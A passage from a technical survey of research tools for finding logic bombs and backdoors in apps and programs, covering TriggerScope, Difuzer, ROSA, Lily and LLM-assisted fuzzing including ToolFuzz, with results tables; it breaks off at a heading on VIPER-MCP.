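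The papers on J-Force, LExecutor and Treefix report no tests on agent tools. The browser extensions are probably the closest match, since they are also small third-party programs that can act on a user's data.

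## TriggerScope and related systems: deciding which unexecuted branches matter

Forced execution can run almost any branch, but most programs have more branches than an analyst can examine. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single Android app may contain hundreds or thousands of conditions. Several research groups have therefore built systems that select the branches most worth examining.

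*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) proposed judging a branch mainly by its condition and less by the code behind it. Its example is a navigation app for soldiers that requests the shortest route from its server until a certain date, and a long one after that. The request looks normal because any navigation app contacts a server. But it is odd for the app to compare today's date with a fixed one before choosing a route.

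Reaching this code in a sandbox would not be enough to expose it. Fratantonio and colleagues point out that an automatic system cannot recognise the long route as wrong without a detailed description of what the app should do. (ROSA, a later fuzzing system, tries to judge runs after they have happened.)

### How TriggerScope selects a branch

TriggerScope examines the app without running it.

1. It uses symbolic execution to recover what each condition means. In compiled Android code, the date check has become a test of whether some number is zero. TriggerScope labels values that come from the clock, the phone's location or an incoming text message, and records what the app does with them.
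2. It works out the full condition for reaching each block of code within a function.
3. It marks a condition as suspicious if it is unusually narrow.
4. It checks whether the code behind a suspicious condition performs a sensitive operation. If that code only sets a value that a later condition tests, TriggerScope also checks the code behind the later condition.

The second step also simplifies conditions, which prevents many false alarms. The navigation app displays a route whichever branch it takes. Let *p* mean that the date has passed, and *q* mean whatever else must be true for the function to run. The condition for displaying the route is then "(*p* and *q*) or (not *p* and *q*)", which reduces to *q*. The display does not depend on the date, so TriggerScope ignores it.

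For the third step, the researchers wrote rules that count a condition as narrow if it compares the current time with a constant, the phone's location with fixed limits, or a message's text or sender with a pattern written into the code. A game's check for whether a few seconds have passed also uses the clock, but does not qualify. A final filter removes comparisons with 0 or −1, which usually only check whether the app has stored a time yet.

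The list of sensitive operations is deliberately broad. It includes every Android function that requires a permission, plus anything that touches files.

### From 9,313 apps to 35

Fratantonio and colleagues collected 9,582 free apps from the Google Play store that used the clock, the location or text messages. TriggerScope finished analyzing 9,313 of them within its limit of one hour per app, and 90% of those took less than 13 minutes each. Some apps belong to more than one group in the table.

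| Apps remaining | Time | Location | Text messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzed | 4,950 | 3,430 | 1,138 | 9,313 |
| With any check of this kind | 1,026 | 137 | 223 | 1,386 |
| With a suspicious check | 302 | 71 | 89 | 462 |
| With a sensitive operation behind it | 30 | 23 | 64 | 117 |
| After the final filter | 10 | 8 | 17 | 35 |

The researchers counted all 35 as false alarms, a rate of 0.38%. Most were harmless, such as apps that stopped working after an expiry date and one that welcomed users near Yamagata railway station in Japan.

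Two were backdoors. MyRemotePhone lets people find their phone by sending it a text message, but it also sent the phone's coordinates to anyone whose message contained two particular strings. RemoteLock unlocks a phone when it receives a keyword chosen by the owner, but every copy also accepted the same long string. The researchers read both conditions in TriggerScope's output, installed the apps on real phones and sent matching messages. Both backdoors worked, confirming that real input could reach them.

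TriggerScope also found a trigger in all 14 malicious apps it analyzed. An outside team had written 11 of them for a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The other three were real malware, including RCSAndroid, a surveillance program sold to governments. The result is good, but the set was small, and the researchers had chosen apps whose triggers were of the three kinds TriggerScope looks for.

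It is harder to say what TriggerScope missed among the ordinary apps. The researchers read the 82 apps that the final filter had removed and found nothing of interest. They also spent about ten minutes on each of 20 apps that had no suspicious check and again found nothing, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out misses.

### A second version with 3,099 alarms

Samhi and Bartel (2021) tried to replicate these results in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. TriggerScope's developers could not share the program, so Samhi and Bartel wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description.

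They could obtain only three of the 14 malicious apps. TSOpen found the same triggers in all three, and one more in an app that sends spam on a fixed date.

The list of ordinary apps had been lost, so Samhi and Bartel collected 11,338 new ones using the same criteria. TSOpen finished analyzing 7,297 of them and flagged far more than TriggerScope had.

| Apps remaining | TriggerScope | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
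| Analyzed | 9,313 | 7,297 |
| With a suspicious check | 462 | 4,824 |
| With a sensitive operation behind it | 117 | 3,636 |
| After the final filter | 35 | 3,099 |

Samhi and Bartel report a false alarm rate of 27.3%, calculated over all 11,338 apps. The rate is 42% when calculated over only the apps TSOpen finished analyzing, which is the method the TriggerScope paper uses for its own rate.

The researchers also ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps of all kinds. It finished analyzing 405,810 and flagged 99,651. About 70,000 of the flagged apps, or 17.2% of all those analyzed, had no detections on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The researchers treat 17.2% as the lowest plausible false alarm rate.

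Much of the difference between the two programs' results arises before sensitive operations are considered. TSOpen found a suspicious check in 66% of the ordinary apps and TriggerScope in 5%, so they probably define a narrow check differently. One of TSOpen's false alarms, in the payment-card scanning library card.io, also suggests this. The library keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out. That check measures elapsed time, whereas the TriggerScope paper describes numbering each clock reading partly to tell recurring checks from fixed dates.

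Samhi and Bartel varied one factor at a time to find the cause. The age of the apps, the time limit and the call-graph algorithm made little difference. Excluding common libraries reduced the number of flagged apps from 3,099 to 1,701. They reached 0.3% only by ignoring all code outside each app's own package, and in some apps that excluded more than 93% of the code.

They also shortened the list of 12,755 sensitive functions, which included functions that display text on the screen or write to a log. They removed functions at random and had to delete more than 90% of the list to reach TriggerScope's rate. They estimate that TSOpen would then miss 70% to 95% of malicious apps, compared with 45.7% for the full list. These figures probably overstate the misses, because every unflagged malicious app counted as a miss, even if it contained no logic bomb.

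TriggerScope's developers responded positively to the paper and saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design, but they were unable to run TriggerScope on the new apps. Samhi and Bartel could not find out whether TriggerScope had filtered out libraries, though they believe it must have done at least that. The difference remains unexplained, and anyone who builds a similar system from the published description should not expect a false alarm rate of 0.38%.

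### The same check in good and bad apps

Even a perfect copy of TriggerScope would flag harmless apps, because they use the same kinds of check as malicious ones. Samhi and Bartel describe a malicious app, com.allen.mp, that waits until ten days after a stored date and then sends details of the phone to a remote server. TrackMe, a harmless app, also compares the date with a limit, but it does this to check whether the free trial has ended.

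Text messages raise the same problem. MyCarTracks, another ordinary app, reports the phone's position when it receives a fixed command, much as MyRemotePhone did. Some of the apps that TriggerScope flagged offered this service safely by checking who had sent the message. An analyst who finds a sensitive call behind a narrow condition still has to learn what the user agreed to and who is allowed to give the command before deciding whether it is a feature or a backdoor.

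Samhi and Bartel still found TSOpen useful for analyzing one app at a time. In 200 apps they examined by hand, its output let them locate any malicious code in less than two minutes on average. They also published TrigDB, a collection of 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 harmless apps with similar triggers.

### Difuzer: learning what is normal

Most sensitive operations behind a condition are routine, as in *HiSenDroid*'s results. Samhi and colleagues designed Difuzer to find the suspicious ones, which seem out of place, such as a calculator reading the phone's location. They call a suspicious operation a logic bomb only if it is also malicious.

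Difuzer flags conditions that differ from those in harmless apps, instead of using fixed rules to identify narrow conditions. It first finds conditions that depend on information about the phone or its surroundings, using a list of 1,285 functions that supply such information. It then describes each condition by nine features, including how many sensitive functions the guarded code calls, whether that code uses the value just tested, and whether the app calls the same functions elsewhere. The researchers trained it on 10,000 conditions from harmless apps.

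Researchers ran Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps. Excluding library code, the apps had an average of 14.6 conditions each that depended on the listed information, and Difuzer kept an average of 0.24 per app. It flagged 259 apps, and the researchers read the code of 102 of them. They judged the flagged code suspicious in 101, which gives the reported precision of 99%, but found logic bombs in only 30.

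Difuzer also flagged 3.54% of harmless apps, slightly more than the share of malicious apps it flagged (2.59% without library code and 3.39% with it). A flag is therefore no evidence that an app is malware, though it may help an analyst decide where to look in an app already under suspicion. Conditions that check the phone's model were a better sign of malware, with 374 in the malicious apps and 19 in the harmless ones.

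The researchers compared Difuzer with their own copy of TriggerScope. In the 102 apps they had already read, the copy found two of the 30 logic bombs. They then read 102 apps that the copy had flagged and confirmed its finding in five. Difuzer detected two of those five and found logic bombs in five other apps. Nobody knows how many logic bombs both systems missed.

### Planting logic bombs to count the misses

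To count the logic bombs a tool misses, researchers need apps in which they already know where the bombs are. Samhi and colleagues built TriggerZoo by automatically adding a condition and some guarded code to real apps from Google Play. They started with 2,000 apps and succeeded with 406. The additions combine 10 kinds of trigger with 14 kinds of behaviour, taken from known examples. The added behaviour is malicious in 240 apps and harmless in 166. The researchers inspected 118 of the apps and confirmed that all contained the new code and still ran.

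| | Difuzer | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious additions flagged | 134 of 230 (58.3%) | 32 of 215 (14.9%) |
| Harmless additions flagged | 41 of 156 | 15 of 148 |
| Share of flagged apps that were malicious | 76.6% | 68.1% |

The first row is the most useful because no test on unlabelled apps could have produced it. Difuzer missed about 40% of the planted logic bombs. TSOpen did much worse, but it checks for only three of the ten trigger types.

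The last row depends heavily on the mix of apps. More than half of TriggerZoo's apps contain a malicious addition, a far higher share than in real app stores. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 apps contained a logic bomb. If Difuzer detected 58.3% of them and flagged 3.54% of the other apps, it would find 58 bombs and raise about 3,500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

Planted bombs also differ from real ones in location and behaviour. The program that planted them chose a random location in the developer's own code, usually only a few calls from where the app starts. It labelled each addition by the guarded behaviour alone and counted closing the app as malicious, although ordinary apps sometimes close themselves. A detector could do well on TriggerZoo and still miss a bomb that someone carefully fitted into the surrounding code.

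A detector's measured success can depend heavily on which bombs are planted. In *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) tested their detector for industrial controller programs on two versions of the same benchmark. It found 149 of 150 bombs in the first version, with no false alarms. The detection rate fell to 49% on the second version, which added bombs with more complicated arithmetic that caused the solver to time out.

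### Reanimator: recognising code that ran elsewhere

Malware authors often reuse code, so a behaviour that stays dormant in one program may have run in another. *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2010) presents Reanimator, a system that takes advantage of this reuse.

When a program does something recognisable in the sandbox, such as intercepting network traffic, Reanimator traces the instructions responsible. It removes general-purpose library code, adds closely connected instructions that the trace missed, and stores the structure of the resulting code. It can then search other programs for code with the same structure, taking about a quarter of a second per program.

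The researchers made ten of these models from four malware samples. They applied six of the models, all from one bot, to 14,761 other programs that were probably bots too.

| Behaviour | Seen in the sandbox | Matched by Reanimator |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting network traffic | 163 | 474 |
| Recording keystrokes | 0 | 413 |
| Stopping another program | 4 | 462 |

None of the 163 programs that intercepted traffic in the sandbox was among the 474 matches. The two groups implemented the same behaviour differently, and each model matches only one implementation. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a program lacks the behaviour.

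A successful match is more reliable. The ten models matched none of 1,949 ordinary Windows files. The researchers also compared Reanimator's matches with a plagiarism detector's on a separate set of 207 bots with available source code. In all five cases where Reanimator reported a match and the plagiarism detector gave a low score, Reanimator was right. However, a match does not show what triggers the code or whether it can be triggered at all.

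Milani Comparetti and colleagues note that Reanimator cannot find a logic bomb until at least one sample has triggered in the sandbox. It could help with an incident like the MemTensor attack, where several packages contained the same program. It would not have helped with the first copy, but one run that exposed the program's behavior might have been enough to search the other packages for it.

### Behaviour dispatchers

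Malware that accepts commands usually contains code that compares each command with a list and chooses what to do. Park, Sahin and colleagues call this code a behaviour dispatcher in *Identifying Behavior Dispatchers for Malware Analysis*. In the Dexter bot, for example, a series of branches compares one variable with the commands for updating the server address, checking in and downloading new malware. An analysis that starts at these branches can skip the earlier decryption and still reach all three actions.

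BDHunter, a 2021 system, looks for at least three connected blocks of code in which most blocks make a comparison and the comparisons share a variable. It also recognises loops that go through a table of commands. A second method gives weights to suspicious system functions and looks for the point from which a program can reach many of them.

Park and colleagues checked the results by hand on 302 malware samples. BDHunter found at least one real dispatcher in 280 of them. In 77.4% of those, a real dispatcher was among its first 20 candidates, and in about 90% one was among the first 100. This saves a lot of reading, since one sample contained 7,927 functions. Dispatchers for remote commands appeared in 202 samples, while only 18 had one that depended on time. A single date check, like the one in the NuGet packages, does not fit the main pattern.

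The researchers then tested whether knowing the dispatcher's location helped concolic execution. They used 75 samples from nine families, 49 of them from one family. With the location, their engine triggered 13 malicious behaviours in runs of up to 15 minutes. Without it, the engine triggered five, three of which needed extra work by an analyst. The symbolic execution tool angr triggered one when given up to 12 hours per sample.

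The paper reports these results as 13 times and 2.6 times more behaviours, but the counts are small. The guided runs also needed an analyst to look through the candidates and give the engine the right location. When the solver failed, the engine could force a branch, as X-Force does, so some of the 13 behaviours may still need confirming with a valid input.

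## ROSA: searching for backdoors with coverage-guided fuzzing

TriggerScope and Difuzer look for suspicious conditions in an app's code without running it. A fuzzer instead runs the program on a huge number of inputs and relies on chance, with some guidance, to get past the conditions. Researchers at Université Paris-Saclay and Télécom Paris built ROSA around a fuzzer to search for backdoors in ordinary programs such as web servers and image libraries.

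### How the fuzzer chooses its inputs

The first fuzzers had no guidance. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) recounts a 1990 study in which Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 Unix programs, and between 25% and 33% of them crashed or hung.

A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which code each input reaches. ROSA uses AFL++, the successor to the fuzzer AFL. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older document about AFL, describes the basic loop.

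1. The tester supplies one or more seeds, such as a small valid file.
2. The fuzzer takes an input from its queue and mutates it. It may flip single bits, add small numbers, insert values that often cause trouble (such as the largest possible integer), delete a piece or join two inputs together.
3. It runs the program on the result. Extra code at each branch records which edges the run takes and roughly how often.
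4. If the run takes a new edge, the fuzzer adds the input to the queue. It does the same if the run takes a known edge a clearly different number of times, such as twice instead of once. It discards most other inputs.
5. The fuzzer returns to the second step, and can now mutate the inputs it has just added.

In one experiment, AFL's developer fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies changes to files, starting from a plain text file. The text file alone reached 163 edges. Blind mutation reached 265 in about as many cycles as the guided runs took. Fuzzing guided by edges reached 2,070, and fuzzing that also used counts of how often each edge ran reached 2,597. The experiment covered only this one program.

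The fuzzer avoids path explosion by comparing edges rather than whole paths, but it may discard an input that combines edges it has already seen in a new way. For example, after the two parcel-price tests that covered every edge, the input that gives a price of minus 1 would add no new edge, so the fuzzer could discard it.

### Four small checks or one large one

The following harmless functions both recognise the letters RIFF, which many sound files begin with.

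```python
def one_at_a_time(text):
    if text[0] == "R":
        if text[1] == "I":
            if text[2] == "F":
                if text[3] == "F":
                    return "sound file"
    return "unknown"

def all_at_once(text):
    if text[0:4] == "RIFF":
        return "sound file"
    return "unknown"
```

Suppose the seed is "test". In the first function, a mutation to "Rest" passes the first check and takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it. From there it can reach "RIst", then "RIFt", then "RIFF". If each character is one byte, with 256 possible values, a fuzzer that changed only the character being checked at each step would need about 256 tries per step, or about 1,024 in all. A real fuzzer needs more tries because it also changes the other characters.

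In the second function, "Rest" takes the same edges as "test", so the fuzzer discards it. The edges change only when all four letters are correct. The chance of guessing them at random is 1 in 4,294,967,296, which is also Ichikawa's figure for a comparison with a 32-bit number. At 1,000 runs per second, finding the letters would take about a second in the first function and about 50 days in the second.

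*AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes two published remedies, both of which AFL++ includes in some form. LAF-Intel rewrites the program during compilation so that it compares long values one byte at a time, which makes the second function resemble the first. RedQueen checks whether either value in a comparison appears in the input and, if so, replaces it with the other. In the second function, it would find "test" and "RIFF" and substitute one for the other directly.

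RedQueen works only if the compared value appears in the input in a recognisable form, so neither remedy helps much with a hash or a digital signature. Fioraldi and colleagues found that each fuzzing technique they evaluated improved results on some programs and worsened them on others.

### The oracle problem

Besides reaching a backdoor's code, a fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a run shows a problem. The usual oracle treats a crash as a problem, but a working backdoor does not crash the program. If an input made a file server open a hidden command line, an ordinary fuzzer would add that input to its queue because the run took new edges, but it would report nothing.

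Most fuzzing has this limitation. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, examined 1,068 fuzz drivers from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. A fuzz driver is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library under test. They found that 63.9% of the drivers relied on crashes alone, and only 18.9% checked whether the library worked correctly.

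Such a check is hard to write because the tester rarely knows the right output for a random input. A metamorphic oracle avoids this problem by comparing runs whose outputs should be related. For example, the tester may not know how many pages a search engine should find for "red", but a search for pages containing both "red" and "bicycle" should not find more.

Qian and colleagues had language models write relations of this kind and build them into ten existing drivers. The models produced 12,351 new versions, of which 6,228 were valid. In three hours of fuzzing, the valid versions covered an average of 18.7% more edges and triggered 1,528 distinct crashes. These crashes probably come from far fewer bugs, since the versions were all based on the same ten drivers.

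### How ROSA recognises a backdoor

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a metamorphic oracle for backdoors. Its example is sudo, a Unix program that runs a command with another user's privileges after checking a password. Suppose someone has added a fixed password that always works. Almost every wrong password leads to an error message, but the fixed password starts a new process and runs the command. ROSA looks for inputs that take a similar path through the program to other inputs but have different effects.

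To observe the effects, ROSA records which types of system call the program makes, such as opening a file or starting a process. A program needs system calls to affect anything outside itself. The search has two phases.

In the first phase, ROSA fuzzes the program for one minute and stores the inputs that reach new edges, along with their edges and system calls. These inputs represent normal behaviour. In the second phase, it fuzzes for hours. For each new input, it finds the stored input with the most similar set of edges and compares the two sets of system calls. If they differ, ROSA reports the new input as suspicious.

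The paper illustrates this with a program that has four edges.

| Input | Edges taken | Number of edges that differ | System calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | read, open |
| Stored input A | 1, 3 | 2 | open |
| Stored input B | 2 | 3 | Not compared |

A is the closer match. The new input made a "read" call and A did not, so ROSA reports it. (The project page, BINSEC's *ROSA*, says that a later version of the paper makes minor corrections to how ROSA selects the stored input.)

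A difference this small could easily be harmless, so a person has to review each report. The reviewer reruns both inputs and checks the system calls that differ. This took about two minutes per input. For ProFTPD, a file server that attackers had tampered with, the calls showed the program starting a root shell.

If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some normal behaviour and later reports it as suspicious. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and store it as normal. Kokkonis and colleagues tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and at least 72% of runs succeeded at every setting. They chose one minute using the same programs they then used for the evaluation, so the results may slightly overstate ROSA's performance.

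### Seventeen backdoors

No standard collection of backdoors existed, so the researchers assembled one, called ROSARUM. It contains seven authentic backdoors, four from router software and three from attacks on open-source projects. The other ten are synthetic. One is the sudo example, and a researcher outside the ROSA project planted the remaining nine in programs from an existing fuzzing benchmark. The ROSA developers did not know how those nine worked when they searched for them.

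They ran ROSA ten times on each program, for up to eight hours on eight processor cores. The average times below include the runs that reached the time limit.

| Program | Where the trigger is | Runs that found it | Average time | Inputs to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belkin router, standard seeds | Web address | 0 of 10 | – | 4 |
| Belkin router, specialised seeds | Web address | 7 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 |
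| D-Link router | Web request field | 10 of 10 | 15 min | 9 |
| Linksys router | Network packet | 10 of 10 | 1.5 min | 1 |
| Tenda router | Network packet | 10 of 10 | 4 min | 2 |
| PHP | Web request field | 9 of 10 | 2 h 4 min | 8 |
| ProFTPD | File server command | 6 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 |
| vsFTPd | User name | 10 of 10 | 6 min | 4 |
| sudo | Password | 10 of 10 | 8 min | 1 |
| libpng | Image metadata | 8 of 10 | 2 h 25 min | 2 |
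| libsndfile | Sound file metadata | 7 of 10 | 5 h 5 min | 12 |
| libtiff | Image metadata | 10 of 10 | 12 min | 3 |
| libxml2 | XML structure | 10 of 10 | 27 min | 14 |
| Lua | Text in a script | 9 of 10 | 4 h 8 min | 12 |
| OpenSSL | Text of a calculation | 10 of 10 | 22 min | 1 |
| PHP's unserialize function | Text in a stored object | 10 of 10 | 1 h 5 min | 1 |
| Poppler | PDF comment | 10 of 10 | 49 min | 6 |
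| SQLite3 | Database keyword | 10 of 10 | 1 h 3 min | 26 |

ROSA found all 17 backdoors at least once. It succeeded in 156 of 180 runs (87%), taking about an hour and a half on average. In each of the 24 failed runs, AFL++ never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did produce one, the oracle recognised it.

ROSA's score of 17 out of 17 includes the backdoor in the second Belkin row, which it never found with AFL++'s standard seeds for web servers. It found the backdoor only after the researchers switched to very simple requests that contained little more than a web address. They reasonably argue that an address is an obvious place to hide a trigger, but a tester who did not think of this would have found 16 backdoors.

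On average, a reviewer would have to pick seven inputs at random from ROSA's reports for a 95% chance of including one that triggers the backdoor. This number can be lower than the total number of reports, but the workload still seems manageable. For SQLite3, the worst case, the reviewer would check about 26 inputs, while the fuzzer had kept an average of 4,705.

Kokkonis and colleagues identified four earlier backdoor detectors, from 2013 to 2017, but only Stringer was still available and working. Stringer searches a program for fixed pieces of text that might be part of a trigger. It was on average 1,928 times faster than ROSA but found only four of the 17 backdoors (those in PHP, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile). It also left an average of 308 pieces of text to check, each of which required working out what the surrounding machine code did. ROSA did better on these programs, though its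 own developers had assembled the collection of test programs.

### Triggers that ROSA can and cannot reach

All 17 triggers are values in the program's input. ROSA can find such a trigger if AFL++ can generate the value, which does not have to be a single fixed word. One input can also contain a series of commands, and the input that exposed the ProFTPD backdoor was 14 lines long.

None of the triggers depends on the date, the machine or an earlier session. ROSA changes only the input, which would not have got a program past the date check in the NuGet packages. Triggers that depend on an earlier session pose a similar problem, because AFL starts each input in a fresh copy of the program and nothing in the program's memory carries over to the next.

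The researchers left the XZ Utils backdoor out of ROSARUM because of its signature check. Kokkonis explained at the FOSDEM 2026 conference that ROSA leaves exploration entirely to AFL++. ROSA therefore also has AFL++'s more ordinary difficulties with complicated file formats and slow programs.

Even when the right code runs, ROSA can detect only certain effects, because it records the type of each system call but not the file or address involved. The flaw in the Git server for agents involved staging a private file in place of an ordinary one, and a program may well use the same types of call for both. ROSA also works only on compiled programs for Linux on x86-64 processors, so, like X-Force and PMP, it is a poor fit for most agent tools.

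### Lily: checking each new version

A search that takes hours and ends with a manual review may be acceptable before a company installs a new router, but it is too slow for a project that changes its code several times a day. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) therefore built Lily, which fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes and compares it with the previous one. In *Not In My Git Yard*, they are less positive about ROSA than in the earlier paper, and say that someone has to calibrate its first phase carefully for each program.

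Lily runs the new version on the inputs the fuzzer kept from earlier versions and records which sets of system calls are normal. It then fuzzes the new version and reports an input only if the resulting set of calls matches none of the normal ones and the old version produces a different set for the same input.

Both conditions are needed to keep false alarms rare. The researchers tested Lily 20 times on each of 432 harmless commits (recorded changes to a project's code) and 50 harmless releases.

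| Rule for reporting an input | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| The calls are unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| The old version did not make these calls | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Two releases of libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms in the release test, so the 4.3% rate is a poor guide to a typical project. But even a 0.2% rate would mean about ten false alarms a year for a project with 5,000 commits a year.

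In tests on the 13 open-source programs in ROSARUM, Lily found the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs on commits (90%) and 828 of 1,000 runs on releases (83%), and it found every backdoor at least once. It also reduces how much a person has to read. For vsFTPd, the tampered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily's report highlighted seven.

*Not In My Git Yard* concludes that Lily could have prevented the real attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. This is convincing for vsFTPd, where every run found the backdoor, but less so for ProFTPD, where only 34 of 80 runs on releases did. A single ten-minute run on a ProFTPD release would more likely have missed it. The researchers attribute the low success rate to the early fuzz drivers used with the older releases.

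Lily cannot find a backdoor that was in the program before the comparisons began, so the researchers suggest running ROSA once beforehand. Lily also depends heavily on the fuzz drivers. Across 337 commits that changed code, fuzzing reached only about 32% of the lines on average, mostly because the drivers did not cover the relevant parts of the program. With newer drivers, coverage was typically close to complete. All the backdoors in the test were in code that the drivers could reach, so the 90% detection rate does not apply to changes that the fuzzer never runs.

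## ToolFuzz and VIPER-MCP: test inputs written by a language model

ROSA found the Belkin router's backdoor only after the researchers chose simpler seeds. A language model is trained on text about thousands of formats and could make similar choices, so several groups have used one to write the test inputs.

A mutation fuzzer treats its input as a sequence of bytes. If a hotel booking tool has an argument called "check_in", described as a date in the form 2026-12-05, nearly everything that random mutation produces will fail the tool's first check. A language model can use the name and description to propose 29 February or a date last year. If it also has the source code, it can identify which values the program compares the argument with. Models are already used similarly in concolic execution, where they propose inputs that satisfy a path's conditions.

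### A model inside the fuzzer

The benefit depends heavily on how the fuzzer uses the model. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) connected AFL++ to four open models. AFL++ can run a program more than 3,000 times a second, and a model takes far longer to answer, so they designed the fuzzer to continue its ordinary mutations while it waited. The model received up to 2,000 bytes of an input and some information about the program, and returned an altered version that was supposed to keep the file format plausible.

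The researchers compared the models on six programs from FuzzBench, Google's test set for fuzzers. For each program, the table shows the best-performing model's change in branch coverage relative to AFL++ alone, in percentage points. The prompts included three examples of good answers.

| Program | Input | After 1 hour | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType | Fonts | +0.40 | +1.54 |
| OpenH264 | Video | +0.79 | +0.24 |
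| OpenThread | Network packets | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| curl | Web responses | −0.28 | −0.55 |
| libpng | Images | −0.22 | −0.77 |
| libpcap | Network captures | +0.08 | −5.25 |

The gains were small, and only two remained after four hours. These figures also make the models look better than they would in practice, because a tester would not know in advance which one to pick.

A larger test used only Meta's Llama 3.3. After four hours, the combined system beat AFL++ on only five of 26 targets, even counting the best of three prompts for each. On the database program SQLite, it covered 26.9% of branches, while AFL++ alone covered 63.3%. The combined system's coverage of SQLite was the same with every prompt and did not increase between one hour and four. A fuzzer that still had its ordinary mutations should have made some progress in that time, so the way the researchers connected the two programs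 may partly explain the result.

About 35% of the queries to Llama 3.3 timed out. Typically, 70% to 80% of its answers had a valid format. Coverage tended to be lower where the model repeated itself, and adding examples to the prompt often made it repeat itself more. Newer models would probably make better suggestions, but a model call will still be much slower than flipping a few bits.

### A model that writes the seeds

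The model's speed matters less if it runs before fuzzing starts. *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to read a program and write seeds for it. A second model predicts which lines each seed would execute, without running the program. FuzzWise keeps a seed only if the prediction includes new lines. Once predicted coverage reaches 100%, FuzzWise instead prompts GPT-4 for inputs that are likely to cause errors.

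The test programs were 50 Java and 50 Python submissions to programming contests, all known to contain mistakes. With FuzzWise's seeds, the Java fuzzer JQF-AFL covered an average of 89.35% of statements in five minutes and found two errors per program. With its own random seeds, it covered 80.45% and found one error per program.

Before any further fuzzing, FuzzWise's seeds covered about 78% of statements on Java, slightly less than the 80% covered by a set that JQF-AFL had produced by mutation and then trimmed. They still exposed twice as many errors as that set. On Python, they covered more than 60%, compared with only 25% for the ordinary fuzzer.

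In one Java program, JQF-AFL reached every statement whether it started from its own seeds or from FuzzWise's, but it found no errors with its own seeds and eight with FuzzWise's. As with the division by zero in the parcel-price function, the fuzzer's own seeds led it to run the faulty lines, but not with the values that made them fail. A language model that has learned what usually goes wrong in programs can supply such values.

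Dhulipala and colleagues acknowledge that FuzzWise handles only programs of around 150 lines or slightly more, and that it predicts coverage less well for unfamiliar libraries. GPT-4 may also have seen similar contest solutions in training. Many agent tools are just as short, but they rely much more on libraries and online services.

### ToolFuzz: requests that make a tool fail

An agent tool can work as its developer intended and still fail in use because its description leaves out something the agent needed to know. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases by writing user requests, running an agent on them, and checking for runtime errors and wrong answers.

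For runtime errors, ToolFuzz begins without the agent.

1. It calls the tool directly with many generated arguments and notes which ones make it fail.
2. It tells an agent to call the tool with exactly those arguments, to check that the failure also occurs that way.
3. A language model writes an ordinary user request that should lead to one of the failing arguments.
4. The agent handles the request, and ToolFuzz records whether the tool fails.

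Detecting wrong answers raises the oracle problem again, because ToolFuzz generates its own questions and has no correct answers to compare against. Like ROSA, it compares related runs. It writes several versions of the same question, for instance with "San Francisco" in one and "SF" in another, and checks whether the agent treats them alike. In one case, different wordings of a question about the drive from Paris to Lyon gave distances of 465 and 939 kilometres.

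Relying only on differences in output would raise many false alarms, because some tools never return the same output twice. ToolFuzz also asks a model the questions directly and takes the majority answer as the expected one. It reports a set of questions only if the agent passed different arguments, the outputs differed, and a model judged that the agent's answers differed from the expected answer.

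Milev and colleagues tested 32 public tools for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and 35 tools they had written. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write test requests from each tool's documentation, with and without its source code.

| | Documentation only | Documentation and code | ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests tried for runtime errors | 28,824 | 20,440 | 3,297 |
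| Requests that caused one | 11,326 | 6,939 | 999 |
| Distinct runtime errors | 38 | 42 | 41 |
| Wrong answers reported | 124 | 178 | 1,156 |
| Wrong answers confirmed by hand | 11 | 15 | 622 |

All three methods found about the same number of distinct runtime errors, but ToolFuzz needed a sixth to a ninth as many requests. Access to the source code helped most with the researchers' own tools, whose code often specifies the inputs they reject. ToolFuzz found more of the errors from online services.

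The difference in wrong answers is much larger. ToolFuzz's false-discovery rate, the share of its reports that were mistaken, was 46%, compared with more than 90% for the other two methods. The 622 confirmed cases are requests rather than separate faults, so many may share a cause.

One fault was in a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the user asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent added "2020" to the search words, and the tool returned a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, which the tool's description did not mention. Adding the syntax to the description fixed the problem.

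The researchers also checked whether requests meant for one group of tools would lead the agent to use another, and 492 requests did. This matters for approval rules because the harm a request can do depends on which tool the agent picks.

However, ToolFuzz tests correctness rather than security, as *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) notes. It does not check for side effects, so it would report nothing if a tool deleted a file and then returned a sensible answer.

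### VIPER-MCP: from an argument to a sink

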